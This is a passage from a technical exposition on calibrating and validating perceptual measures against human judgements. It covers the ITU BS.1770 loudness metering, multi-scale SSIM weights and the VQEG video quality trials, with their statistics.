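where I is the intensity of the stimulus, S the strength of the sensation and K a constant that depends on the units. For loudness n is about 0.3, according to Skovenborg and Nielsen (2004), in *Evaluation of Different Loudness Models with Music and Speech Material*, so a sound needs ten times the intensity to seem twice as loud. This is one reason why meters read in decibels, where each tenfold increase in intensity adds 10.

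Loudness also depends on frequency. To draw an equal-loudness curve, experimenters ask listeners to adjust tones of different frequencies until each sounds as loud as a reference tone, then plot the chosen levels. Inverting the curve gives a filter that weakens the frequencies people hear poorly. The A- and B-weightings in sound-level meters approximate such curves, so their shape comes from listeners' matches rather than a search for the highest correlation. The curves change shape with the overall level, so any fixed filter is a compromise.

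Tones are also poor substitutes for television programmes. The ear adds up loudness across frequency bands, so wideband noise sounds the equivalent of 11 to 18 dB louder than a pure tone of the same power. A meter with a single filter adds up only power, so it can't reproduce this effect. Tests with speech and music are needed to show how much this matters for those sounds.

### The broadcast loudness trial

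In September 2000 the ITU set up a group to find a meter that would track the loudness of broadcast programmes. The group first needed human labels, so listeners at five sites heard excerpts from real television and radio and adjusted the level of each in steps of 0.25 dB until it sounded as loud as a recording of a woman speaking English. The reference played at 60 dB(A), a typical level for watching television at home. Each listener heard the excerpts in a different random order, could switch between them instantly, and was told to match the whole sound, not just the speech.

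ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2023), the current text of the standard that came out of this work, reports that this first test had 97 listeners and 96 mono excerpts. Skovenborg and Nielsen report only 49 excerpts, 13 of them music and most of the rest speech.

Seven companies and research organisations then submitted ten meters, without disclosing how they worked. In *Evaluation of Objective Loudness Meters* (Soulodre, 2004), the Communications Research Centre in Ottawa compared their readings with the listeners' matches, and did the same for several basic measures. One of these was Leq, the average power of the signal in decibels:

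Leq(W) = 10 log₁₀ [ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (x_W² / x_Ref²) dt ]

Here T is the length of the excerpt, x_W is the signal after a weighting filter W, and x_Ref is a reference level. Plain Leq uses no filter. Leq(RLB) uses the "revised low-frequency B-curve", a high-pass filter that removes very deep bass and leaves most of the signal unchanged.

Leq(RLB) did best, with a correlation of 0.982, and plain Leq was almost as good. Some of the submitted meters, which contained detailed models of hearing, were statistically indistinguishable from Leq(RLB). The trial is therefore good evidence that the extra modelling gained little on these excerpts, though only weak evidence that Leq(RLB) is more accurate. Because Leq(RLB) is also very cheap to build, that was enough to prefer it.

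Soulodre worked at the centre that ran the comparison and had contributed the winning measure, Leq(RLB). Some entrants suspected that the excerpts were too alike, which would have hidden the advantages of a more detailed model. The organisers invited them to send excerpts that they expected Leq(RLB) to get wrong, but only two entrants did. Twenty people then matched the loudness of 96 new excerpts. *Stereo and Multichannel Loudness Perception and Metering* (Soulodre and Lavoie, 2005) describes a third test, which extended the work to stereo and surround sound.

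The table gives correlations for the multichannel version of the measure, which became the standard.

| Test | Excerpts | Listeners | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96 mono | 97 | 0.979 |
| Second | 96 mono, from the new submissions | 20 | 0.985 |
| Third | 48 mono, 48 stereo, 48 surround | 20 | 0.980 |
| All three | 336 | – | 0.977 |

The second test is the most persuasive because people with a competing product tried to find the measure's weaknesses, yet its correlation did not fall. The correlation may have risen slightly because the new excerpts were more varied, which raises a correlation even if the errors stay the same size.

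### Recommendation BS.1770

The ITU published the algorithm in 2006 as Recommendation BS.1770. It filters each channel twice, first to imitate the effect of the listener's head on incoming sound and then with the RLB filter. The two filters together are known as K-weighting. The algorithm then takes the mean square zᵢ of each filtered channel and combines the channels:

Loudness = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀ Σᵢ Gᵢzᵢ

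The constant cancels the filters' gain at about 1,000 hertz. The weight Gᵢ is 1 for the left, centre and right channels and 1.41 for the two surround channels, because sounds from behind may seem louder. A sound therefore measures 1.5 dB higher in a surround channel than in a front one. The algorithm leaves out the separate channel for deep bass effects.

Agreement with listeners determined few of these values. The head filter comes from an acoustic model that treats the head as a rigid sphere. In the first test, the algorithm with this filter correlated slightly less well with listeners' judgements (0.979) than Leq(RLB) did without it (0.982). The ITU later lowered the surround weight from 4 dB to 1.5 dB and found no significant effect on the results, so the listening data don't show which value is better. Small changes to the filter coefficients also make little difference.

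The 2023 text adds tests of newer formats, in which software decides how to distribute sounds among the loudspeakers. For 31 excerpts played over layouts of 2, 5 and 22 loudspeakers, the correlations ranged from 0.952 to 0.960, with typical errors of 1.8 dB. The basic filters, which the ITU set seventeen years earlier, still work reasonably well for these formats. However, the standard warns that the algorithm is generally unsuitable for pure tones.

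### A search over rise and fall times

BS.1770 gives one loudness figure for a whole programme, but someone mixing sound needs a meter that follows the loudness as it changes. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation looked for suitable rise and fall times for such a meter, and ITU published the work as Report BS.2103. The study is an unusually clear early example of choosing settings by their agreement with human judgements, because it varied several settings together and published nearly all the results. Its 49 recordings and the listeners' matches came from the first loudness test.

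The engineers tried three frequency weightings: none, K-weighting, and a curve from an earlier listening test with bands of noise. For each they varied the rise and fall times. These are the correlations for K-weighting, with times in seconds:

| Fall time | Rise 0.005 | Rise 0.01 | Rise 0.02 | Rise 0.05 | Rise 0.1 | Rise 0.2 | Rise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | – | – | – | – | 0.9677 | – | – |
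| 0.2 | – | – | – | – | 0.9721 | 0.9677 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.9655 | 0.9668 | 0.9691 | 0.9722 | **0.9735** | 0.9733 | 0.9677 |
| 1.0 | – | – | – | – | 0.9717 | 0.9729 | 0.9730 |
| 2.0 | – | – | – | – | 0.9671 | 0.9702 | 0.9731 |

The optimum is very flat. Four other combinations come within 0.0006 of the best, and a hundredfold change in rise time moves the correlation by only 0.008. With 49 recordings, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.9735 runs from about 0.95 to 0.985, which is wider than the whole range of correlations in the table. Comparisons between settings are more precise because they use the same recordings, but probably not precise enough to identify the best one. Better evidence for the top-scoring pair is that CBS Laboratories had arrived at the same times in the 1960s using a different loudness model.

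The frequency weighting mattered more. With equal rise and fall times, the correlation was 0.968 for K-weighting, 0.961 for no weighting and 0.935 for the noise-derived curve. The best times also depended on the weighting:

| Weighting | Best rise time | Best fall time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-weighting | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | 0.9735 |
| None | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.9640 |
| Noise-derived curve | 0.001 s | 0.2 s | 0.9567 |

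The engineers tried no rise time shorter than 0.001 seconds, so the best value for the noise-derived curve may be even shorter. The very short rise time may also have compensated for a filter that suited these recordings badly. Someone who tuned the times with one filter and then switched to another would have had the wrong times.

The combination that correlated best with human judgements read 2.2 dB higher on average than a K-weighted meter with equal rise and fall times, because a needle that rises quickly and falls slowly spends more time near the peaks. The correlation did not show this offset, which was the reason for recommending equal times. Using equal times lowered the correlation only slightly.

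The correlations are also high partly because the recordings varied widely in loudness. With equal times, the K-weighted meter had a correlation of 0.9677 and a typical error of 1.11 dB, which together imply that the recordings' loudness had a standard deviation of about 4.4 dB. If the recordings had varied half as much and the errors had stayed the same, the correlation would have been about 0.86.

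A larger problem is that the labels described the overall loudness of each recording, while a moving meter shows loudness from moment to moment. The engineers chose these labels because the meter was mainly meant to help control long-term loudness. But when they watched the display, the noise-derived curve, which had the lowest correlation, seemed to follow momentary loudness better. If they had wanted to measure momentary loudness, they could have chosen the wrong filter by relying on these labels.

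The report did not base every setting on agreement with human judgements alone. It recommended a minimum time constant of 0.1 seconds, partly because a faster display tires the eyes, and Japanese trials favoured even slower meters. The engineers chose the shape of the response using laboratory data on how the loudness of a tone builds up. An exponential response followed the data to within 0.1 dB, while a plain average over a 0.1-second window was up to 2 dB off. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) nevertheless specifies a plain average over 0.4 seconds for its momentary loudness meter.

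### Sounds that the calibration left out

A meter can fail on material unlike its calibration sample. The original BS.1770 tests used short excerpts of fairly even loudness, and the meter failed on quiet films. ITU's *Algorithms to measure audio programme loudness and true-peak audio level* (2007) averages power over the whole programme, so a programme that is silent half of the time reads 3 dB lower than its audible half. In *Determining an Optimal Gated Loudness Measurement for TV Sound Normalization* (2010), Grimm, Skovenborg and Spikofski found that this made the film *No Country for Old Men* read too low. A broadcaster that used the reading to set the film's level would have played it 4 to 5 dB too loud beside advertisements.

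The remedy was a gate, which leaves quiet passages out of the average, but its threshold was a new setting that loudness matches couldn't determine. Listeners can match the loudness of a ten-second excerpt, but for a film with long silences the result depends on which excerpt they hear. Grimm and colleagues therefore designed a test that imitated an evening of television. Broadcast engineers would listen to film and concert passages of up to six minutes, alternating with advertisements and announcements, all adjusted with the same gate setting. They would then hear the same sequence with other settings and rank the versions by how little they wanted to change the volume. This ranking is closer to what viewers care about than a loudness match, but the test took about six hours for three sets of sequences.

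The current standard divides a programme into overlapping 0.4-second blocks and discards those below an absolute threshold of −70. It averages the remaining blocks, discards any that are more than 10 dB below that average, and averages the rest. Because the second threshold moves with the programme's level, turning the whole programme up or down hardly changes which blocks count.

BS.1770 also misjudges the loudness of some individual instruments. Pestana, Reiss and Barbosa (2013), in *Loudness Measurement of Multitrack Audio Content using Modifications of ITU-R BS.1770*, had noticed that the algorithm often underestimated the loudness of hi-hats, shakers and tambourines, whose sound is confined to high frequencies. They took five songs of 9 to 11 tracks each and set every track to the same BS.1770 loudness. Forty listeners then adjusted the tracks until all sounded as loud as the vocals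 or, in other runs, the kick drum. If the algorithm had been right, they would have left the levels alone. For some instruments, the average adjustment exceeded 4 dB with the vocals as the reference and 8 dB with the kick drum.

The measurements only partly supported the original suspicion. The higher a track's frequencies were, the more the algorithm underestimated its loudness, and average frequency explained about half of the variation in the errors. Measures of how percussive a sound was, or how narrow its frequency band was relative to its pitch, had no significant relation to the errors. Listeners' judgements also varied widely, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 dB overall, and the size of the errors depended on the reference track.

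Pestana and colleagues then searched for better settings by varying the standard's 4 dB head-filter gain and 400-millisecond measurement window. They used four definitions of error, and each gave a different optimum.

| Error to minimise | Window | Filter gain | Reduction in that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error, relative to the vocals | 280 ms | 10 dB | 14% |
| Largest single error | 320 ms | 5 dB | 3% |
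| Gap between the highest and lowest error | 600 ms | 8 dB | 29% |
| Total error, relative to the average track | 580 ms | 9 dB | 21% |

All four new pairs of settings use more gain at high frequencies, so more gain is probably right, but some have a longer window than the standard and others a shorter one. Three professional mixing engineers rated how equal the tracks sounded in mixes made with the standard settings and with three of the new pairs. All three new pairs beat the standard, and the 280-millisecond window with 10 dB of gain scored highest. The pair with the 29% reduction scored lowest of the new ones, so the size of a pair's improvement on its own measure was a poor guide to what the engineers preferred. Three engineers and four songs are too few to settle the values, and the new settings increased the errors for kick drum, bass and acoustic guitar.

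### Matching images to weight five scales

The same kind of calibration is possible for pictures. Structural similarity, or SSIM, is a formula that scores a distorted image by comparing it with the original. It takes a small patch x of one image and the same patch y of the other, and makes three comparisons:

brightness: l = (2μₓμ_y + C₁) / (μₓ² + μ_y² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σₓσ_y + C₂) / (σₓ² + σ_y² + C₂)

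structure: s = (σₓ_y + C₃) / (σₓσ_y + C₃)

Here μ is the mean of a patch's brightness, σ is the standard deviation of that brightness, and σ_xy is the covariance of the two patches. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the results stable when a denominator is near zero. Each comparison equals 1 for identical patches. SSIM multiplies the three comparisons and averages the product over the image.

How visible a detail is depends on the screen and the viewing distance, so Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik (2003), in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, made the comparison at several levels of detail. Their method blurs both images slightly, halves their resolution, and repeats this until there are five versions, called scales, from fine to coarse. The overall score is

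SSIM = [l₅]^α₅ · ∏ⱼ₌₁⁵ [cⱼ]^βⱼ [sⱼ]^γⱼ

Each exponent sets the weight of its scale, so damage at a scale with a larger exponent lowers the score more. To keep the number of settings small, Wang and colleagues used the same exponent for all the comparisons within each scale and made the five exponents add up to 1.

Vision scientists had already measured how sensitivity varies with fineness of detail. It peaks at about four cycles, or pairs of light and dark stripes, per degree of the visual field. But those measurements concern simple stripes that are only just visible, whereas image quality concerns obvious damage to complicated pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment:

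1. They took ten small original images, including faces, landscapes, plants and manufactured objects.
2. For each, they synthesised 60 distorted versions, at twelve levels of damage for each of the five scales. The level was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixels.
3. In each version the damage was confined to one scale. A search procedure started from random noise and looked for the distortion with the worst SSIM score at the required level.
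4. Eight observers, one of them an author, chose one image from each scale so that all five seemed equal in quality.
5. The researchers averaged the positions of the chosen images over observers and originals, then scaled the results to add up to 1.

The weights from finest to coarsest scale were 0.0448, 0.2856, 0.3001, 0.2363 and 0.1333, which fit older vision research quite well. At the experiment's viewing distance, the first halving of resolution removes details of 8 to 16 cycles per degree, the second removes 4 to 8 and the third 2 to 4, so the two largest weights fall on either side of the known peak in visual sensitivity. However, a single set of weights averages over quite different pictures, since each observer's judgements varied more from image to image than different observers' judgements varied on the same image.

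Wang and colleagues kept people's opinion scores for the test rather than searching for the five weights that correlated best with them. They used 344 compressed images from the public LIVE collection, each with a mean opinion score based on 13 to 25 ratings, and fitted the same type of curve as in the video quality trials before computing correlations. The multi-scale formula had a correlation of 0.969. Versions that used only one scale ranged from 0.938 to 0.963, and peak signal-to-noise ratio, the most widely used measure at the time, reached 0.905.

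The multi-scale version's gain over the best single scale is only 0.006, but the comparison favoured the single-scale version, which was the best of five on the test images. The multi-scale weights came from other images and another task. Matching also shows directly how much damage at one scale people consider equal to a given amount at another, whereas opinion scores show this only indirectly. However, each synthetic image contains damage at only one scale, while ordinary compression affects several at once. Wang and colleagues called the approach "still rather crude".

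### Re-calibration by difference scaling

Nine years later, Charrier, Knoblauch and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing Multiscale SSIM for Compression via MLDS*, re-estimated the exponents using a different kind of judgement. They objected that opinion scores only put images in order. If an observer rates two images 3 and 4, and two others 7 and 8, nobody can tell whether the differences in quality look equally large. Observers may also use the scale differently from one another.

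Their alternative, maximum likelihood difference scaling, asks about differences directly. Each trial shows four versions of one picture, arranged as two pairs, and the observer says which pair differs more in quality. The method then assigns each version i a value ψᵢ. It assumes that the observer compares the two differences with some random error:

Δ = |ψᵢ − ψⱼ| − |ψₖ − ψₗ| + ε

where ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The observer picks the first pair when Δ is above zero. For example, if the values differ by 0.3 in one pair and 0.2 in the other, and σ is 0.1, the observer should pick the first pair 84% of the time. The fitted values are those that make the observer's actual choices most probable, with the original image fixed at 0 and the most compressed at 1.

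Thirty observers judged 15 pictures, each at nine quality levels produced by JPEG2000 compression. Charrier and colleagues gave each comparison its own exponent at each scale, 15 in all. They then fitted the exponents with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best candidates, to bring the formula's scores close to the difference scales. The fitted exponents look very different from those of 2003.

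| Scale | 2003: contrast and structure | 2012: brightness | 2012: contrast | 2012: structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (finest) | 0.045 | 0.192 | 0.961 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.217 | 0.010 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.203 | 0.010 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 5 (coarsest) | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Almost all the weight for contrast moved to the finest scale, which had the smallest weight in 2003. Charrier and colleagues then tested both sets of weights against opinion scores from LIVE and from TID2008, a collection with 17 types of distortion. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

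| Images | 2003 exponents | 2012 exponents |
|---|---|---|
| LIVE: JPEG2000 compression | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| LIVE: JPEG compression | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| LIVE: white noise | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| LIVE: blur | 0.973 | 0.963 |
| LIVE: all | 0.946 | 0.976 |
| TID2008: JPEG2000 compression | 0.970 | 0.981 |
| TID2008: contrast change | 0.635 | 0.543 |
| TID2008: all | 0.854 | 0.860 |

The improvement on LIVE as a whole and the gains for compression on TID2008 were statistically significant, but the overall gain on TID2008 was not. The new exponents did better on the kind of damage the observers had seen, and worse on blur, most kinds of noise and changes of contrast. As with the loudness meter's time constants, very different settings often gave similar agreement, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the individual weights are right.

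The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from difference scaling, because the 2012 version also had 15 adjustable exponents instead of 5 and its calibration images contained real compression. A fairer comparison would fit the same 15 exponents to opinion scores for the same pictures. Difference scaling also cannot show that compression harmed one picture more than another, as opinion scores can, because every picture's scale runs from 0 to 1. Despite their objections to opinion scores, Charrier and colleagues still needed them to show that the new exponents were better.

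## Validation trials of speech and video quality measures

Charrier and colleagues tested their exponents on public collections of rated images. Developers can keep adjusting a formula until it agrees with public ratings, so good agreement is weak evidence about new images. A validation trial prevents such tuning by having developers submit finished measures before independent laboratories choose new material, collect ratings and compare them with the measures' scores. It therefore tests whether settings found by calibration still work on material the developers have never seen.

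### The first video trial

The Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) formed in October 1997 to advise the ITU on measures of television picture quality. Ten organisations, including NASA, the Japanese broadcaster NHK and several telephone companies, each entered one measure. Some entries simulated the stages of human vision, and others combined measurements of edges, motion and colour. VQEG required entrants to submit their final software before 7 August 1998.

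VQEG's *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2000) describes several precautions against tuning. Independent laboratories selected 20 scenes and sent them to the developers only after the developers had submitted their measures. The group as a whole picked 16 kinds of video system, but the laboratories set the exact coding parameters and kept them secret. Developers ran their own measures on the videos, so the laboratories recalculated the scores for 32 of the videos and checked that the results matched to within 0.1%.

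The systems ranged from 768 kilobits to 50 megabits per second, and some involved worn analogue tape copies or transmission errors. VQEG feared that with such a wide quality range, viewers would give all the better videos similar scores near the top of the scale. It therefore ran one test at low bit rates (up to 4.5 megabits per second) and another at high ones (3 megabits per second and above). Each test had 50 Hz and 60 Hz television versions, which made four tests of 90 clips each.

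Eight laboratories recruited 297 non-expert viewers, who cast 26,715 votes. Viewers watched the original and the processed version of a scene for eight seconds each, then watched both again, without knowing which was which. They marked the quality of each on a continuous scale from "bad" to "excellent". The human label for a clip was the difference between the two marks, averaged over viewers.

A measure's raw scores can be in any unit, and ratings tend to flatten out at the ends of the scale. VQEG therefore converted each measure's score O into a predicted rating with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. A common form with four parameters is

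predicted rating = a + (b − a) / (1 + exp[−c(O − d)])

where a and b are the levels at the two ends, d is the midpoint and c sets the steepness. The curve never changes direction, so it can't improve the order in which a measure ranks the clips.

VQEG then compared predicted and actual ratings using Pearson's correlation, a version of Pearson's that accounted for how much viewers varied on each clip, and Spearman's correlation. It also calculated the outlier ratio, the share of clips whose prediction misses the average rating by more than twice that average's standard error. The table gives Pearson's correlation for each test and the outlier ratio for all clips combined.

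| Developer | 50 Hz, low rate | 50 Hz, high rate | 60 Hz, low rate | 60 Hz, high rate | Outlier ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPqD | 0.868 | 0.672 | 0.869 | 0.755 | 0.650 |
| Tektronix/Sarnoff | 0.792 | 0.643 | 0.850 | 0.728 | 0.656 |
| NHK/Mitsubishi | 0.799 | **0.809** | 0.756 | 0.677 | 0.725 |
| KDD | 0.566 | 0.689 | 0.673 | 0.578 | 0.703 |
| EPFL | 0.704 | 0.635 | **0.891** | 0.746 | 0.611 |
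| TAPESTRIES | 0.430 | 0.077 | 0.472 | 0.396 | 0.844 |
| NASA | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.732 | 0.765 | 0.636 |
| KPN/Swisscom | **0.871** | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.602 | **0.578** |
| NTIA | 0.782 | 0.700 | 0.779 | 0.556 | 0.711 |
| PSNR (for reference) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 0.733 | **0.801** | 0.678 |

The tenth entry, from the German institute IFN, is missing because its developers ran it only on the types of damage it was built for. VQEG added PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, as a reference point. PSNR expresses the average squared difference between pixels in decibels.

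A different measure came first in each test, and PSNR came first in one. Eight of the nine entries were statistically equivalent to one another and to PSNR by all three correlations, and seven were by the outlier ratio. Corriveau, Webster and colleagues, in *Video Quality Experts Group*, give the number of equivalent measures as eight or nine, apparently counting PSNR.

"Equivalent" here means only that the trial found no statistically significant difference between the measures. The significance test compared their results across the four tests, so it could detect only large and consistent differences. KDD's correlations (0.57 to 0.69) were not significantly worse than KPN's (0.60 to 0.87). Some measures had large leads in one test that did not hold in the others. For example, EPFL's measure beat PSNR by 0.16 in one 60 Hz test but trailed it by 0.055 in the other.

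VQEG had stronger evidence for its conclusion that no measure could replace human viewers, and it recommended none to the ITU. In the 50 Hz test at low bit rates, each laboratory's ratings correlated between 0.962 and 0.968 with the average of the other three laboratories, while the best measure reached 0.871. The 60 Hz test at low bit rates was a partial exception, because one laboratory's ratings correlated only 0.775 with those of the other three, while EPFL's measure reached 0.891 against all four. The remaining laboratories reached 0.92 or more, so the exception was due more to one unusual panel than to a measure as good as human viewers.

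NTIA, a US government agency, reported that its measure predicted the average quality of whole video systems very well. Most of the measure's errors were on certain scenes with fine detail, where it predicted more damage than viewers could see. Every system processed the same scenes, so these errors largely cancelled in the averages, as they can for AI judges.

### Whether a narrow range of quality explains the tie

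The 2000 report offered three explanations for PSNR's good results. The wide variety of damage may have lowered the accuracy of measures tuned to only a few types. VQEG had also aligned every processed video with its original and corrected its brightness and colour levels before any measure was applied, and PSNR does badly on misaligned pictures. Finally, everyone watched at the same distance on similar screens, so measures that can allow for viewing conditions gained no advantage.

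On its page of completed trials, VQEG now gives another reason: each of the four datasets covered a narrow range of quality. Ratings in the narrowest dataset spanned only 39% of the scale, according to Pinson's *The Precision and Repeatability of Media Quality Comparisons*. Splitting the bit rates between two tests was partly responsible for the narrow ranges. The split may have been unnecessary, because viewers gave the two systems that appeared in both tests about the same average ratings in each.

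A narrow range of quality lowers correlations, as with the loudness recordings, but it doesn't obviously make a good measure tie with a poor one. Suppose two measures correlate with ratings at 0.94 and 0.80. If the spread in quality that each measure tracks were halved and their errors stayed the same size, the correlations would fall to about 0.80 and 0.56, leaving the better measure still clearly ahead.

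The trial's figures also suggest that the narrow range of quality is only a partial explanation. When VQEG combined the two television formats, eight of the nine entries had lower correlations at high bit rates than at low ones, which fits the explanation, but PSNR's correlation rose from 0.764 to 0.800. Pooling all four tests gives a much wider range of quality, yet seven entries still fall between 0.75 and 0.83, with PSNR at 0.78. VQEG warned that pooling was not strictly valid because different viewers had rated each set. Even so, the narrow range probably explains the low correlations better than it explains the tie, since the alignment and a weak significance test also contributed to the tie.

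### The second video trial

VQEG's second *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* (2003) describes a trial designed to show differences between the measures. The trial covered only digital television at 768 kilobits to 5 megabits per second, and the laboratories chose clips to span quality from very poor to very good. Measures now had to align the videos themselves, as they would in real use. Six of the eight developers who began the trial finished it. Three laboratories recruited 93 viewers, 66 for the 525-line format used in North America and 27 for the 625-line format used in most of Europe.

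In the report, VQEG also compared each measure with a new upper limit on performance, a hypothetical optimal measure that predicts every clip's average rating exactly. Even this measure has some error on individual viewers' ratings, because viewers disagree and a measure gives each clip only one score. VQEG divided each real measure's mean squared error on individual ratings by the optimal measure's, so a ratio of 1 would be the best possible.

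| Developer | 525 lines: correlation | 525 lines: error ratio | 625 lines: correlation | 625 lines: error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.759 | 1.96 | 0.884 | 1.35 |
| British Telecom | 0.937 | 1.26 | 0.779 | 1.65 |
| Yonsei University | 0.857 | 1.59 | 0.870 | 1.39 |
| CPqD | 0.835 | 1.68 | 0.898 | 1.30 |
| Chiba University | 0.681 | 2.22 | 0.703 | 1.85 |
| NTIA | 0.938 | 1.26 | 0.886 | 1.34 |
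| PSNR | 0.804 | 1.80 | 0.733 | 1.77 |

VQEG could separate the measures by comparing their errors. NTIA and British Telecom shared first place in the 525-line test, and NTIA, NASA, CPqD and Yonsei shared it in the 625-line test. PSNR was significantly worse than the best measures in both tests. No measure matched the optimal one, which would have required the ratio to be below about 1.07 in the 525-line test. VQEG still judged some of them good enough for ITU standards.

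NTIA's measure was the only one in the leading group in both tests. British Telecom's fell from joint first to fifth of six when the format and clips changed, much as rankings of AI judges can change between datasets. The 525-line test alone gave no reason to prefer NTIA's measure to British Telecom's.

Oddly, the report's test for correlations found no significant differences at all. It required a gap of 0.35 in the 525-line test and 0.55 in the other. But it used the number of viewers as the sample size, although the correlations were over clips, and it applied a standard error meant for transformed correlations to the raw ones. The usual transformation is Fisher's:

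z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

Fisher's z-transformation converts NTIA's correlation of 0.938 to 1.72 and PSNR's 0.804 to 1.11. With 63 clips, the standard error of the difference is √(2/60) = 0.18. The gap of 0.61 is more than three standard errors, so correlation could have separated the two measures.

The trial also showed that a seemingly minor setting, the method of aligning the videos, can change how well a measure agrees with viewers. Three groups calculated PSNR for the 525-line clips using different alignment methods, and their results correlated with viewers' ratings at 0.61, 0.70 and 0.79, ignoring the sign. For the 625-line clips, all three correlations were between 0.70 and 0.72. A comparison between PSNR and a newer measure may therefore depend on which alignment software the researchers used.

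### Resolving power and kinds of error

A correlation doesn't tell an engineer whether a change of two points in a measure's score is worth acting on. Brill, Lubin and colleagues (2004), in *Accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics*, proposed a statistic that does, called resolving power. It is the smallest difference between two scores that corresponds, on average, to a statistically significant difference in people's ratings. ITU's *Methodological framework for specifying accuracy and cross-calibration of video quality metrics* (2004), also known as Recommendation BT.1676, sets out the calculation:

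1. Convert the ratings to a scale from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the worst damage), and use a fitted curve to convert the measure's scores to the same scale.
2. For every pair of clips i and j, find the difference between the measure's scores, and test the difference between the ratings with z = (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / √(Vᵢ/Nᵢ + Vⱼ/Nⱼ). Here S is a clip's average rating, V the variance of its ratings and N the number of viewers.
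3. Convert z into the probability that the clip with the worse score really has the worse average rating.
4. Group the pairs by the size of the difference in score, and average the probabilities in each group.
5. Find the difference at which this average reaches a chosen level, usually 95%.

On part of the data from the first VQEG trial, Brill and colleagues found a resolving power of 0.20 for PSNR and 0.18 for a commercial measure from Sarnoff. At the 90% level PSNR was slightly better, with 0.14 against 0.15, so neither measure was clearly better on this statistic either. In the second trial's 525-line test, NTIA's measure had the best resolving power, 0.21, and PSNR's was 0.31.

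Those are large differences on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 525-line test, viewers' ratings of a clip had a variance of about 0.019, so with 66 viewers the standard error of the difference between two clips was √(2 × 0.019/66) = 0.024. The panel could distinguish clips whose average ratings were 0.04 apart, a fifth of what the best measure needed.

Pinson reports that industry rejected resolving power because it made even the best measures look almost useless, and argues that the statistic is unfair to those measures. It applies a significance test to the ratings but a fixed threshold to the measure, depends heavily on the dataset, and assumes that panels make no mistakes. These are good reasons not to apply a measure's resolving power to other material. They matter less when comparing measures on the same clips, because all the measures are tested against the same panel and dataset.

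The ITU also classifies the mistakes a measure can make when comparing two clips, A and B, once the user has set the difference below which two scores count as equal.

| | People rate A higher | People find no difference | People rate B higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure favours A | Correct | False differentiation | False ranking |
| Measure finds no difference | False tie | Correct | False tie |
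| Measure favours B | False ranking | False differentiation | Correct |

Brill and colleagues consider a false tie the least harmful error and a false ranking the worst. Raising the threshold makes the measure treat more pairs as equal, which produces fewer false rankings but more false ties. People can therefore choose the threshold according to how much each error matters for their purpose. An engineer checking whether a cheaper encoder harms the picture might accept some false alarms to avoid false ties, whereas someone choosing between two suppliers would mainly want to avoid false rankings.

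In the second trial, VQEG found the threshold that gave each measure its lowest total error rate. That rate was 18% for NTIA's measure in the 525-line test and 20% in the other, compared with 32% and 34% for PSNR. Error rates ranked the measures in almost the same order as correlation did, so they added little to the choice between measures, but they are much easier to act on than correlations.

### The precision of panels and measures

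ITU's Recommendation P.1401 (2020), a guide to testing and comparing measures that predict quality ratings, collects these statistics for sound, pictures and video. They include the root mean squared error (the typical size of a prediction error), the outlier ratio and Pearson's correlation. The recommendation also gives a significance test for each and a method for comparing many measures at once.

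It also includes a version of the root mean squared error that allows for uncertainty in the ratings by ignoring any part of an error that falls inside the confidence interval of the average rating. If a clip's average rating is 3.6, give or take 0.2, a prediction of 3.7 counts as no error and a prediction of 4.0 counts as an error of 0.2. The drawback is that a small panel has wide intervals, which make every measure look better.

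P.1401 helps standards bodies decide which measure is most accurate. Pinson wanted to help companies decide whether to trust a measure, pay for a panel or rely on the opinions of a few engineers. She collected ratings from dozens of studies and first examined how precise panels are. On the usual five-point scale, a carefully run test with 24 people can reliably distinguish two clips whose average ratings differ by about 0.5. With nine people, the difference has to be 1.0 to 1.4.

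Panels rarely contradict each other outright. Pinson compared 88 pairs of laboratories that had rated the same material. On average, the two laboratories found significant differences in opposite directions for about 0.15% of clip pairs. She treats anything above 1% as a sign that the laboratories used different methods or different kinds of people. Much more often, one laboratory finds a significant difference that the other misses.

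Pinson then simulated informal judgements by drawing one, two or three viewers from one laboratory in the first VQEG trial and comparing them with 24 viewers from the other laboratories. A single viewer typically ranked 10% to 13% of pairs in the opposite order to the panel of 24 (a false ranking), and three viewers 6% to 8%. Each measure can be described by the number of viewers who would make about as many false rankings. Two measures in a later VQEG trial had false-ranking rates of 19% and 22%, higher than a single viewer's.

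Pinson also proposes a confidence interval for the measure itself, defined as the difference in scores at which false rankings and false differentiations together fall to 16.5% of pairs. She derived the 16.5% limit from how often laboratories fail to confirm each other's findings. If the measure also passes a check on how often it agrees with the panel, she describes it as equivalent to a subjective test. This standard is more lenient than it sounds because the limit applies to the two errors combined, so a measure can pass with far more false rankings than two laboratories would produce.

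Pinson warns against using either method to choose between measures. The numbers of people come in coarse steps, so a tiny change in the error rate can move a measure from two people to three. The confidence interval depends on how each measure's scores are spread, and in her results it did not consistently widen as accuracy fell. Someone selecting a configuration would still need the correlations and prediction errors of P.1401, and could then use Pinson's methods to decide how far to trust the chosen configuration.

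### Speech measures and changing networks

A validation trial can test a measure only on the kinds of damage that exist at the time. Telephone engineers have replaced their standard measure of speech quality twice for this reason.

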